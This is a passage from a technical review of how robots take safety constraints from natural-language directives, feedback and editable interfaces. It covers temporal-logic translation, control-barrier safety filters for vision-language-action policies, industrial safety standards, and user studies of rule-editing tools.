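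Other recent systems still use large language models. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate instructions about regions and deadlines. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes SafeGate, which extracts constraints from instructions using a safety standard for personal care robots. SafeGate blocks dangerous commands with a logic solver. For software agents, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% conformance to formal rules and shows that language models can write such rules from ordinary policy documents. However, conformance to a rule does not show that the rule matches the sentence it came from.

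### Connecting the words to the sensors

A robot can't use a formula such as G(p → ¬q) until p and q are connected to predicates it can test, a step called grounding. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) points out that many translation systems skip this step or assume it has already been done.

Their own system starts from a list of the robot's predicates, the objects it knows, and the type of each object. It picks a predicate, then fills each slot with an object of the right type. Suppose a robot has 5 predicates, each with two slots, and 20 objects that fit any slot. Choosing in stages means one choice from 5 and two from 20, instead of a single choice from 5 × 20 × 20 = 2,000 combinations. The system produced formulas logically equivalent to the correct ones 95.5% of the time, 1.4 times the previous best rate.

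The method matches every phrase to an entry on a fixed list, so it may match an unfamiliar object to the wrong entry without warning.

"Near" also needs a number. Signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to measured quantities, can state it directly:

G(on(pot, stove) → distance(robot, stove) ≥ 1 m).

The sentence doesn't specify one metre, so a designer has to supply a default or the robot has to ask. Connell set such a threshold for "very close", which was true when the robot's rangefinder measured less than 5 cm.

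While the rule is active, a person in front of the stove may hide the pot from the camera. The designers must decide whether the robot treats an unseen pot as absent, as still where it was last seen, or as uncertain.

### Naming a hazard the robot does not know

None of this helps if the user points out something that is not on the robot's list, such as a coffee spill. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, use a vision model that can look for objects described in everyday language. When a person says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", the model draws a box around that area in the camera image. The software uses depth measurements to convert the box into a region of the floor and adds it to the robot's forbidden areas. It then calculates the positions and headings from which the robot could no longer avoid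 the region, and a safety filter takes over before the robot reaches one of them.

This calculation starts from the previous solution to save time. It took 3 seconds in a simulated home gym, where the robot's top speed was 1 metre per second, so the robot could travel up to 3 metres before the new rule took effect. The researchers gave the command 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run. The command at 12 seconds came too late for the robot to avoid the exercise area completely, so the filter could only steer the robot out as fast as possible.

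Vague wording made the robot too cautious. When the command named the floor mat and weights, the forbidden region was 0.83 times the correct size. When it named the "exercise station", the region was 4.04 times the correct size and covered most of the room.

On a physical robot, the system kept out of a taped-off area and reached its goal in 26 seconds. A planner with no information about the tape drove straight through the area and took 18 seconds. The filter's formal guarantee applies to the region the software computed, and the vision model can get that region wrong. The published update can add regions, but it has no step for removing one when the user withdraws a command, or for handling a condition such as "while the pot is on it".

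### Rules from reactions and recordings

People may not know what distance they want a robot to keep, but they can tell when it comes too close. *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022) uses such reactions to set a shield's strictness, θ, which could be the minimum distance to people. In an inner loop, the robot trains under the shield. In an outer loop, people watch examples of the resulting behaviour and rate them from "very unsafe" to "very safe". The program uses the ratings to adjust θ, and the robot trains again.

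Lecture slides by one of the researchers, Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, give the update. The program converts the ratings into a distribution of plausible settings and draws n samples from it, with mean x̄ and variance σ². If its current estimate of θ has mean μ and variance v, the new values are

v′ = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/v)  and  μ′ = v′ × (n·x̄/σ² + μ/v).

For example, suppose the shield starts with a distance of 1.0 m and a variance of 0.04, and four samples have a mean of 1.4 m and a variance of 0.16. The starting distance and the sample mean then have equal weight, so the new distance is 1.2 m.

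In a lunar-landing game with simulated raters, the setting still converged when half the feedback was random, but took more episodes. Marta and colleagues also ran two user studies with a mobile robot moving around people and report that the method produced policies people perceived as safe. Their method is slower than a directive because the robot retrains after each change. One distance may also not suit everyone, so *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) includes a personal parameter in its measure of safety.

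EvoPlan, by contrast, extracts rules from recordings and applies them to policies without retraining. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, start with logs of acceptable driving, either by cars or by robots that people steered along pavements. The logs contain no bad examples, so the researchers create some by altering the recordings, for instance to make a robot speed or crowd a pedestrian. A language model then proposes formulas in signal temporal logic, and a program scores them by their robustness, ρ, the margin by which a recording satisfies a formula. If the rule is "always keep at least 0.48 m away" and the closest approach is 0.50 m, ρ is 0.02 m. The score of a formula Φ is

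average ρ on real recordings − λ₁ × average of max(0, ρ) on altered ones − λ₂ × complexity of Φ,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two penalties.

The search of the pavement data produced 17 rules that apply at all times. One sets a minimum clearance of 0.48 m, and another raises it to 0.6 m when fewer than three people are around. The researchers then used the mined rules to shield three trained policies in simulation. The shield predicts the next five steps, and if the robot would break a rule with a person or vehicle close by, it replaces the policy's action with the one that has the largest margin.

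| Policy | Measure | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model driving a car | Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning | Runs ended by a collision | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| Navigation policy trained by imitation | Runs ended by a collision | 30.1% | 5.2% |

The navigation policies reached their goals about as often as before. But the formula is a weaker detector than these reductions might suggest. On separate simulated data, it flagged only 52% of 1,696 contacts with people and raised a false alarm in 22% of 2,599 periods without contact. In the physical robot trials, a simpler distance check rather than the mined formula triggered the replanning.

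Rules mined from recordings can capture habits that nobody thinks to state, such as how much space to leave on a pavement. They will not include one household's wish about a pot unless the recordings happen to show it. The people whose driving supplied the data did not set the rules deliberately, and a pedestrian who wants more space has no way to ask for it.

### Where errors enter and who checks

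Speech recognition, translation, grounding and sensing can each introduce errors. If each step worked 95% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work only 81% of the time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), describes how a misread instruction can pass through planning unnoticed and cause harm only when the robot later touches something.

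| Step | Possible error with the stove directive | Could the user catch it if the robot read the rule back? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | "pot" becomes "pan" | Yes |
| Text to formula | "while" becomes "until" | Yes, if the robot describes the formula |
| Grounding | The wrong pot, or a distance of 10 cm for "near" | Yes, if the robot identifies the pot and states the distance |
| Sensing during the task | The camera misses the pot | No |

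Existing systems rarely give users this opportunity. Yang and colleagues had experts check the formulas, and list dialogue with untrained users as future work. In *T3 Planner*, annotators familiar with formal methods do the checking. Schön and colleagues designed their translator to work without asking for clarification. Connell's robot can acknowledge a command with something like "Okey Dokey", which tells the user that it heard something but not how it interpreted the command. Santos and colleagues pass the vision model's box to the safety filter without first showing it to the user.

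Pek describes a different kind of dialogue, in which a robot that has failed at a task asks a non-expert what it should have done. In a simulated kitchen, a coffee-delivery robot got stuck on carpets, and the person told it never to drive onto them. A shield built from that answer corrected the failure once the robot had trained further with the shield in place. In the slides, Pek warns that incorrect answers may produce fixes that don't generalise.

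If a robot reads a rule back to the user, the software has to generate the sentence from the formula, because repeating the user's own words would sound right even if the translation was wrong. A sentence such as "I'll stay a metre away from the stove whenever the red pot is on it" would let the user correct the distance or the choice of pot. To check whether the user meant "whenever" or "until", the robot could ask about a case in which the two differ: "If you take the pot off and put it back later, should I still keep away?"

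## Does this work for continuous motion and large pretrained policies?

An action mask can forbid using the stove because "cook on the stove" is one entry on a short list of actions. Most policies for robot arms instead output a set of numbers many times a second, typically three for the gripper's velocity, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing its fingers. No combination of these numbers means "use the stove", since moving left at 0.3 metres per second is harmless in one position and knocks over a pot in another.

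In principle, software could remove the harmful velocities from the policy's probability distribution and rescale the rest. But there are infinitely many velocities, so it cannot list them, and many VLA policies don't output the probabilities that rescaling needs. π0.5, for example, turns random numbers into a movement through a series of small corrections. The software could keep drawing movements from the policy until one was acceptable, but each draw means running a large network again. If the pot stands between the gripper and its goal, nearly every movement drawn may hit the pot.

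A safety filter therefore uses projection. It passes on the policy's movement if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise substitutes the closest movement that does.

### The control-barrier program

Many safety filters rely on a control barrier function, h(x), where x describes the positions of the robot and the obstacle. Its value is the safety margin, which is positive while the robot has room to spare, zero at the limit, and negative once the robot has broken the constraint. At every control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

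minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all movements u, subject to ḣ ≥ −α × h(x).

Here u_policy is the policy's own movement, ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under movement u, and α is a positive constant. The filter finds the movement closest to u_policy that shrinks the margin no faster than α times its current size.

Suppose a user says, "Keep the gripper 10 centimetres away from the pan," while the gripper is heading straight for the pan. If d is the distance between them in metres, the margin is h = d − 0.10. When the gripper approaches at speed v, the margin shrinks at the same rate, so ḣ = −v and the constraint becomes v ≤ αh. The table assumes that α is 2 per second and that the policy always commands 0.30 metres per second.

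| Distance to the pan (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest permitted speed, 2h (m/s) | Speed after filtering (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does nothing until the gripper is 25 centimetres from the pan, then slows it more and more. From that point the margin is 0.15 × e^(−2t), which shrinks but never reaches zero. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With α at 10, the gripper would keep full speed until it was 13 centimetres from the pan.

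The filter changes only the motion towards the pan, so if the policy also commands 0.20 metres per second sideways, the gripper can still slide past. If the user gives the command when the gripper is already 8 centimetres away, the margin is −0.02 metres and the highest permitted speed towards the pan is −0.04 metres per second, so the gripper has to back away at 4 centimetres per second or faster.

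Each new constraint adds an inequality to the program, so the program can include a user's directive alongside the designer's constraints, much as a mask includes both lists, U(s) and D(s). Deleting the directive's inequality withdraws it. If the inequalities contradict each other, no movement satisfies them all, as when a mask forbids every action.

The filter formally guarantees that a margin starting at zero or above never becomes negative. This assumes that the filter has the right positions, that the arm moves as commanded, and that the filter corrects the motion continuously. Real controllers hold each command for a short time. If they hold it for 0.05 seconds and α is above 20, the gripper could use up more than its remaining margin in one step.

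### Earlier shields for arms near people

A filter must account for people moving unpredictably rather than treat them as stationary obstacles. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a shield for a six-jointed arm beside a person at work. They noted that an earlier shield for highway driving, which removed unsafe choices from a list, did not transfer directly to an arm.

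The shield assumes that no part of a person's body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from a safety standard. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, a hand could travel 40 centimetres in that time. The shield computes the space the person could reach and the space the arm would sweep while braking. It lets the arm take the next small step only if, after that step, the arm could still stop before the two spaces met. Otherwise the arm follows the stopping motion that the shield verified one step earlier.

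The policy picks a new target for the joints only a few times a second, while the shield can repeat its check about 250 times a second. The proof covers any policy, assuming the sensors locate the person within a known error. It guarantees that the arm has stopped before anyone touches it, but a person can still walk into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with recorded human movements.

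A robot arm that stops before every contact cannot hand someone a cup. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a set of simulated tasks first released in 2023, therefore added a second mode in which the shield slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before contact. In both modes, the designer sets the constraint before the robot starts.

### The protective layer in industrial robots

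Factory robots that share space with people have further protection that works regardless of what the policy or the user commands. The international standards organisation, ISO (2025), revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for these robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools and workpieces. The revision absorbed most of a 2016 specification for robots working alongside people, and added cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that robots in one of two new classes can exert.

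Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot" any more. ISO reasons that only a whole application can be collaborative, since an arm that moves gently is still dangerous if it holds a knife. Part 2 covers three techniques for such applications: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. *Human-Robot Gym* bases its two modes on the last two.

The manuals for Universal Robots' arms give a practical example of this layer. *Configurable Safety Functions* lists limits on speed, force, momentum, power, stopping time and stopping distance. According to the *Safety Functions Table*, the system stops the arm and cuts power to its motors if the arm exceeds a limit or the system detects a fault. The same page gives each safety function a failure rate of less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one failure in about 630 years of continuous operation. This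 is an engineering estimate for the equipment, not a proof about behaviour or a rate measured in trials.

Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration* describes a password that protects these settings, so an ordinary command during a task cannot loosen them. (The manual also prints the default password, so the protection is weak until the owner changes it.)

This layer has no information about pots or pans. An arm that stays within its speed and force limits can still tip over a pan of hot oil, so a directive about a particular object needs a filter above this layer. The kitchen robot might not have this layer, because ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and any setting open to the public.

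### A filter for a frozen VLA policy

To use a control barrier function with a VLA policy, software has to extract an obstacle's position and shape from camera images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a system called AEGIS that does this without changing the policy:

1. A vision-language model receives the task instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
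2. An object detector finds the named object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space. The program discards the farthest 20% as likely errors and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that encloses the points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.
5. At every control step, the filter solves the control-barrier program, with h as the distance between the two ellipsoids.

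The last step takes 0.36 milliseconds, about a fiftieth of the time the policy takes. Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes, with everyday objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. The filter raised the share of episodes without collisions from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over objects that then hid or blocked the target. But in the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

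The paper proves that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the vision-language model picks the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both that object and the gripper. Almost a third of episodes still had a collision, which Hu and colleagues attribute to errors in the steps before the program. Sometimes the model named the wrong object, the detector got its position wrong, or the clean-up of the points removed part of the obstacle. The forearm, which AEGIS doesn't guard, could also hit something.

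The filter can also put the robot in situations the policy was not trained on. To avoid an obstacle, for example, it may lift the gripper higher than it ever was in the training data. The policy may then behave erratically and fail to return to the task, and because it is frozen, it cannot learn from the experience.

### Guarding more of the arm against moving objects

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS in two ways. First, it covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each of which adds one inequality to the program. Second, it follows a moving hazard by fitting an ellipsoid to it once at the start, then tracking a grid of points on the object between camera images and shifting the ellipsoid with them. Repeating the full detection would take about 150 times as long as one tracking update.

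Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the filter on π0.5 in simulation under six conditions. The hazard stayed still in one, and in the other five it moved at 5 centimetres per second, either in a circle, back and forth, or away. The table gives averages over all six. "Safe success" means the robot finished the task without a collision. OSCBF is an earlier filter that acts on the forces in the joints.

| | Collisions | Task success | Safe success |
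|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| With OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| With AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| With the multi-link filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

The multi-link filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its lead in safe success was not statistically significant. The benchmark counts a collision whenever the hazard shifts by more than 1 millimetre. If only recorded contacts between robot and hazard count as collisions, the rate is 53.85% without a filter and 13.17% with the multi-link filter.

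OSCBF's results probably reflect the shape it had to avoid more than its method. When Agarwal and Raghunathan enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of a tight ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in one condition was no longer significantly different from the new filter's.

The study also serves as a check on AEGIS. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran the published code with a different vision-language model and measured collisions in 30.75% of episodes with stationary hazards, close to the 31.1% implied by Hu and colleagues' results.

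Further tests show where the remaining collisions come from. In the condition where the hazard moved farthest, 30 centimetres in one direction, the rates were:

| What the filter knew about the hazard | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Its position at the start only | 30.29% |
| Its position as tracked by the camera | 22.44% |
| Its exact shape and true motion | 18.43% |

Even with perfect information, nearly one episode in five had a collision, so better cameras alone would not eliminate collisions. Several simplifications could contribute. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, and the program only approximates how the forearm moves when the gripper does. If the program has no solution, the robot carries out the policy's original movement. The program also treats the hazard as stationary between updates. In the pan example with α at 10, a pan sliding towards the gripper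 at 5 centimetres per second would push the margin half a centimetre below zero, even if the filter always had the pan's exact position.

Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the lower collision rate as a measured result, not a guarantee. The formal guarantee would require a stationary hazard and exact measurements, among other conditions.

The tests on a physical arm were small, with four tasks and four attempts at each, both with and without the filter. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without. A person carried the hazard across the arm's path, so the attempts were not identical.

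### CarryOn: preferences in the planner, contact in the shield

AEGIS and the multi-link filter each protect one named object and let the arm touch everything else. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. A vision-language model identifies the target and the destination for the current step, and the robot may touch only those and the surface under the target. Everything else in view counts as an obstacle, including objects that no model has identified. The shield guards both the gripper and whatever it is carrying.

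VLA policies output several actions at a time, and CarryOn's shield predicts where each would take the gripper and its load. It passes actions on unchanged until one is predicted to come closer to an obstacle than a minimum distance. Suppose the minimum is 2 centimetres and the predicted distances for five actions are 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 centimetres. The robot carries out the first four, then the policy proposes new actions from the new position. If the first action would come too close, the arm moves a short way up and away from the obstacle.

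Wang and colleagues ran 900 simulated episodes with each combination of policy and shield. One version of π0.5 had received extra training on 19,664 demonstrations of safe behaviour. In the table, a violation means the robot broke a safety constraint at least once in the episode.

| Policy | Violations: alone | with AEGIS | with CarryOn | Violation-free success: alone | with AEGIS | with CarryOn |
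|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAct | 69.3% | 44.8% | 26.1% | 4.3% | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 6.9% | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| π0.5 | 71.1% | 49.8% | 22.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 14.6% |
| π0.5 with safety training | 52.6% | 37.7% | 6.1% | 25.3% | 25.4% | 25.6% |

Safety training alone cut π0.5's violations from 71.1% to 52.6%, while the shield alone cut them to 22.7% without changing the weights. Using both cut them to 6.1%. However, training raised violation-free success more than the shield did, from 6.7% to 25.3%.

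For the safety-trained policy, the shield barely changed that success rate. Sorting the episodes into three outcomes shows what happened instead.

| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished, no violation | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| At least one violation | 52.6% | 6.1% |
| No violation, but task not finished | 22.1% | 68.3% |

In effect, almost all the episodes that the shield made safe ended in failure. Agarwal and Raghunathan saw a milder version of this with stationary hazards, where episodes with neither a collision nor a completed task rose from 1.50% to 21.94%. Failing harmlessly is better than causing a collision, but the robot still hasn't done what the person needed.

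Blocking a movement may reduce task success more than adjusting it. In the hardest tests of avoiding objects in free space, the safety-trained policy completed the task without a violation in 29.3% of episodes under AEGIS and 16.0% under CarryOn. AEGIS can adjust the movement to take the arm around an obstacle, whereas CarryOn depends on the policy to propose a different route. But violations occurred in 54.0% of episodes under AEGIS, compared with 3.3% under CarryOn.

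A physical robot arm had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. With an obstacle added, it completed the task without touching the obstacle in 0 of 20 attempts on its own and 20 of 20 with the shield. The policy had trained on this task, which may explain why it could still finish after the shield intervened. With 20 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate with the shield extends down to 83%.

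In CarryOn, user preferences enter through a planner built on a language model. The planner stores what each user has said about their needs and habits, and uses this record to choose the next step for the VLA policy. If the user revises or withdraws a preference in conversation, the planner replaces or deletes the entry. It is supposed to keep temporary requests out of this long-term memory. In one demonstration, a user with a stored vegetarian preference asked for lunch. The robot lifted a lid where it expected a carrot, found meat, and did not serve it.

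In a sandwich-making test, users stated a preference, the researchers restarted the program, and the users then said only "Make me a sandwich". All 24 steps the planner chose were correct. After users changed their preference in a further conversation, 20 of 24 were correct.

A directive such as "don't use the stove" would go into the planner's memory. The planner should then stop choosing steps that involve the stove, but no action mask or similar mechanism enforces this, and the planner can fail, as the 4 wrong steps out of 24 show. The shield works from the camera images and the current step's target and destination, so a preference affects it only through the planner's choice of step. If the planner sent the robot to the stove by mistake, the shield would treat the stove as a permitted destination.

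### Who names the constraint?

In the three VLA systems, the designers decide that the arm must keep its distance and how large that distance is, and a model, rather than the user, decides which objects the rule covers. The model can choose wrongly. In 6 of 624 episodes, Agarwal and Raghunathan's system guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model gave it a plausible but incorrect name.

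A user could probably supply the name instead, since the object detector only needs a short phrase. Agarwal and Raghunathan tried something similar by replacing the model's phrases with corrected descriptions, and the collision rate stayed at 22.44%. Santos and colleagues' mobile robot already accepts such phrases from a user.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with a picture of the outcome to avoid. The table compares the systems by who specifies the constraint.

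| System | Who names the constraint | When |
|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff's shield, *Human-Robot Gym* | Designer | Before use |
| Universal Robots' safety limits | Whoever has the safety password | Before use |
| AEGIS, multi-link filter | Vision-language model, under a designer's rule | Start of the task |
| CarryOn's shield | Vision-language model names permitted contacts, under a designer's rule | During the task |
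| CarryOn's planner | User, in conversation | Any time |
| AnySafe | User, with an image | During use |

AnySafe suits constraints that are hard to describe as a distance between two objects. In the physical test, an arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush, and the user supplied a photograph of chocolates lying where they should not go. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, converts camera images into lists of numbers. A second network scores how similar the current list is to the one from the user's photograph.

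AnySafe estimates how similar the scene would become to the user's photograph even if the robot did its best to prevent this from then on. If that similarity is too high, a backup policy takes over. During training, the researchers treated any recorded image as a possible constraint, so a new photograph requires no retraining. They compared AnySafe with three filters, each trained for one part of the table. When the user's photograph showed a spot between two of those parts, only AnySafe recognised the danger.

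The similarity threshold determines how closely a situation must resemble a failure for the filter to treat it as one. Agrawal and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples people have labelled as failures or not. The method guarantees that the filter will recognise at least a chosen share of similar failures, such as 90%. In AnySafe, the guarantee covers only the similarity score, not the filter's prediction of where the robot will end up. Kim and colleagues place such statistical support in a separate category between formal proof and plain measurement. Lowering the permitted share of missed failures makes the robot keep a wider margin, again without retraining.

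In the physical test, AnySafe filtered commands from a person controlling the arm remotely and from replays of recorded movements, not from a VLA policy. The method should work with any source of commands, but this experiment doesn't show how a VLA policy would recover after the backup policy moves the arm somewhere unfamiliar. The user's photograph also has to resemble the images the world model was trained on. A user could forbid a new corner of the table, but not a spilled glass of water if the recordings contained no spills.

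## Which interfaces let people write or edit a robot's rules?

Spoken directives are quick to give, but the user can't easily see which ones are still in force. Other interfaces display the rules on a tablet, in a headset or as a list, so that the user can inspect and change them. Depending on the interface, an edit may change a program, a learned motion, the policy itself or a plan.

### Building rules while the robot works

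In trigger-action programming, each rule pairs a condition with an action. Many people already write such rules for devices at home, such as "if it is past 6 pm, turn on the light". *Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Senft, Zinn and colleagues, 2021) adapted this approach to a robot arm that shares a work area with a person.

The user holds a tablet showing live video from a camera on the arm, with icons on the objects the software recognises. They draw coloured zones on the picture and build a rule from menus, for example to make the arm move bolts from the green zone into a box in the yellow zone. The rule applies to every bolt that appears in the green zone. Rules can also depend on whether a zone is free of an object or on an object's state, and the user can create buttons to trigger actions by hand.

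The software checks all the rules twice a second while the arm is idle, so a new rule can take effect within half a second, or once the arm finishes its current movement. If two rules apply at once, a pop-up lets the user choose which goes first and whether to save that choice.

This arm needs no retraining because the rules are its whole program. To stop it from moving bolts, the user deletes the rule that moves them. An overlay instead modifies a learned policy that would act even without rules, so the menu would need a different kind of action, such as "block" or "make less likely".

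Senft and colleagues tested the system with ten engineering students who had at least basic programming experience. The students sorted parts, packed kits, and did an assembly task in which the robot fetched the pieces but only the person could bolt them together. They then repeated the assembly, but had to write all the rules before the robot moved.

Everyone completed the first three tasks, although half needed a partial reset of the workspace during the assembly because they had used a wrong condition or misunderstood what a setting did. When they repeated the task, nine of the ten succeeded without a reset, but they had already solved it once. The system averaged 75.8 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, which places it between "good" and "excellent". The study did not compare it with another way of programming the robot.

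Some students built a set of rules that would work again the next day, while others wrote a rule, let it run, deleted it and wrote the next. One student dragged a small zone from object to object to show the robot what to pick up, which is closer to remote control than to programming. An interface for standing rules may therefore need to have users specify how long each rule should last.

### Drawing constraints around a learned motion

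Trigger-action rules determine when a robot acts, but a user may also want to change how it moves. One method, Concept Constrained Learning from Demonstration, combines recorded movements with rules about them. Mueller's *Abstract Constraints for Safe and Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration* describes these rules as high-level requirements that apply to parts of a learned motion.

A person guides the arm through a task by hand several times and states constraints aloud, such as that a cup must stay upright until it is over the bowl. The software then does the following:

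1. It aligns the recordings in time.
2. It divides them into keyframes, each of which is a distribution of the arm's positions at one stage of the task.
3. It draws positions from each keyframe, discards those that break a constraint, and fits a new distribution to the rest.
4. To perform the task, it picks a permitted position from each keyframe in order and plans a path through them.

Discarding forbidden positions works like an action mask, except that the new distribution replaces the old one.

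In the original method, the person had to think of every constraint while demonstrating. Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *ARC-LfD*, let users add constraints later through an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer images on the real room. The user sees a trail of virtual grippers along the planned path, one for each keyframe, with a red one wherever the position breaks a constraint. They can add three types of constraint:

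| Constraint | What the user sees and adjusts | Possible use in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A flat plane with arrows | Keep the gripper above the pots |
| Orientation | A cone and fan on the gripper | Keep a cup upright |
| Position over a target | An upright cylinder | Stay above the bowl while pouring |

The user adjusts the shape with pinching gestures, chooses the keyframes it applies to, and selects "Send to Robot". The software refits the motion and displays the new trail for approval. The process took an average of 120 seconds per skill and required no new demonstrations.

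Luebbers and colleagues tried the system on three tasks, each taught with eight demonstrations. The robot placed a block in a rotated crate, carried an object over a new obstacle, and poured into a bowl that had been moved. It succeeded each time, but the user was a member of the research team, so the trials don't show whether a newcomer could make the same edits.

The demonstrations must also vary enough for the software to find suitable positions. Suppose the gripper's height at one keyframe follows a normal distribution with a mean of 25 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the user sets a minimum height of 30 cm, 16% of the positions remain, but with a minimum of 40 cm, only about one in 740 does.

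The headset requires the user to pick the right type of constraint. Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes, in *Asking the Right Questions*, present a system called PARSEC that works this out from a complaint. After the robot performs a task badly, the user says what was wrong, for instance "The cup was too close." The software gives each term it knows a value v between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the complaint. It then scores each combination of n terms:

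score = (v₁ + … + vₙ) + (v₁ × … × vₙ) / n.

If "cup" gets 1, "distance" 0.8 and "John" 0.1 (illustrative values), the pair "cup, distance" scores 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 and "cup, John" scores 1.1 + 0.05 = 1.15. The robot therefore asks first whether the problem concerns the cup and a distance. Further yes-or-no questions lead to a complete constraint, such as a minimum distance between the cup and a person. The motion planner uses this constraint on the next attempt, without retraining.

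In three case studies with a robot arm, PARSEC corrected the robot's behaviour significantly faster than a baseline method. Its questions also let the user confirm which objects a rule refers to, a feature that few systems that translate commands into logic have. But it can only suggest constraints that designers have listed, and if the user rejects them all, it ends without a solution.

### Editing a decision tree

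Users can also edit a learned policy directly if it has a readable form. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 50 people and an AI teammate. The test used Overcooked-AI, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soups, rather than a physical robot.

The teammate's policy was a decision tree. Each branching point tested a true-or-false condition, such as whether the teammate was holding an onion, and each end point, or leaf, gave probabilities for actions such as fetching an ingredient. The researchers trained trees with 256 leaves by reinforcement learning, then removed branches that were unreachable or repeated an earlier test. This left trees of two and three leaves that behaved exactly as before.

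Between rounds, some participants could change the tests, actions and probabilities in the teammate's decision tree, or expand it to as many as 16 leaves. They had no time limit, and the edited tree controlled the teammate in the next round without retraining. These edits replaced parts of the policy itself, whereas an overlay leaves the original policy in place.

The researchers assigned ten people to each of five groups:

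| Group | Teammate's policy | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Decision tree | The person viewed and edited it |
| Self-adjusting tree | Decision tree | The AI trained for up to five minutes using the person's recent play, and the person viewed the result |
| Visible tree | Fixed decision tree | The person viewed it |
| Hidden tree | The same fixed tree | The person saw only a pause screen |
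| Neural network | Fixed network trained with many different partners | The person saw only a pause screen |

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more points and were easier to make together.

| | Kitchen with a barrier | Kitchen with optional teamwork |
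|---|---|---|
| Scores from round one to round four | No group improved significantly | The editable and self-adjusting groups improved |
| Neural network against the trees | Better than all four tree groups, by each person's best round | Better than every tree group except the editable one, in the final round |
| Editable against visible tree | No significant difference | Editable tree better in the final round |
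| Visible against hidden tree | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the kitchen with a barrier, the editable group's scores fell after the first round and later began to recover. Paleja and colleagues suggest the teams were still working out how to coordinate, and more rounds might have raised scores further. In rounds three and four, several people in this group scored higher than anyone in the neural network group.

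The network was a stronger player than the tree from the start. With the simulated partners used in training, it averaged 403 points to the tree's 315 in the kitchen with a barrier, and 295 to 171 in the other. Comparing it with the editable tree therefore doesn't isolate the effect of editing. Comparing the editable and visible trees is fairer because they started out identical. In that comparison, editing helped in one of the two kitchens.

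Two simple hand-written programs earned 408 points in the second kitchen by sharing ingredients, far more than any group earned. Similar programs that worked separately earned 306.

Participants' ratings differed only in the second kitchen, where they found the editable tree a more fluent partner than the self-adjusting or hidden tree and viewed it more positively. They trusted the neural network more than those two trees, but did not rate it significantly differently from the editable tree.

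Usability scores for the editing screen varied widely, with a mean of 58.25 and a standard deviation of 27.61. Some people rated it above 75 and others below 35. In the second kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more than others over the four rounds. Most participants were engineering students, so people in an ordinary household might find the editor harder to use than they did.

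### Letting a language model draft the rule

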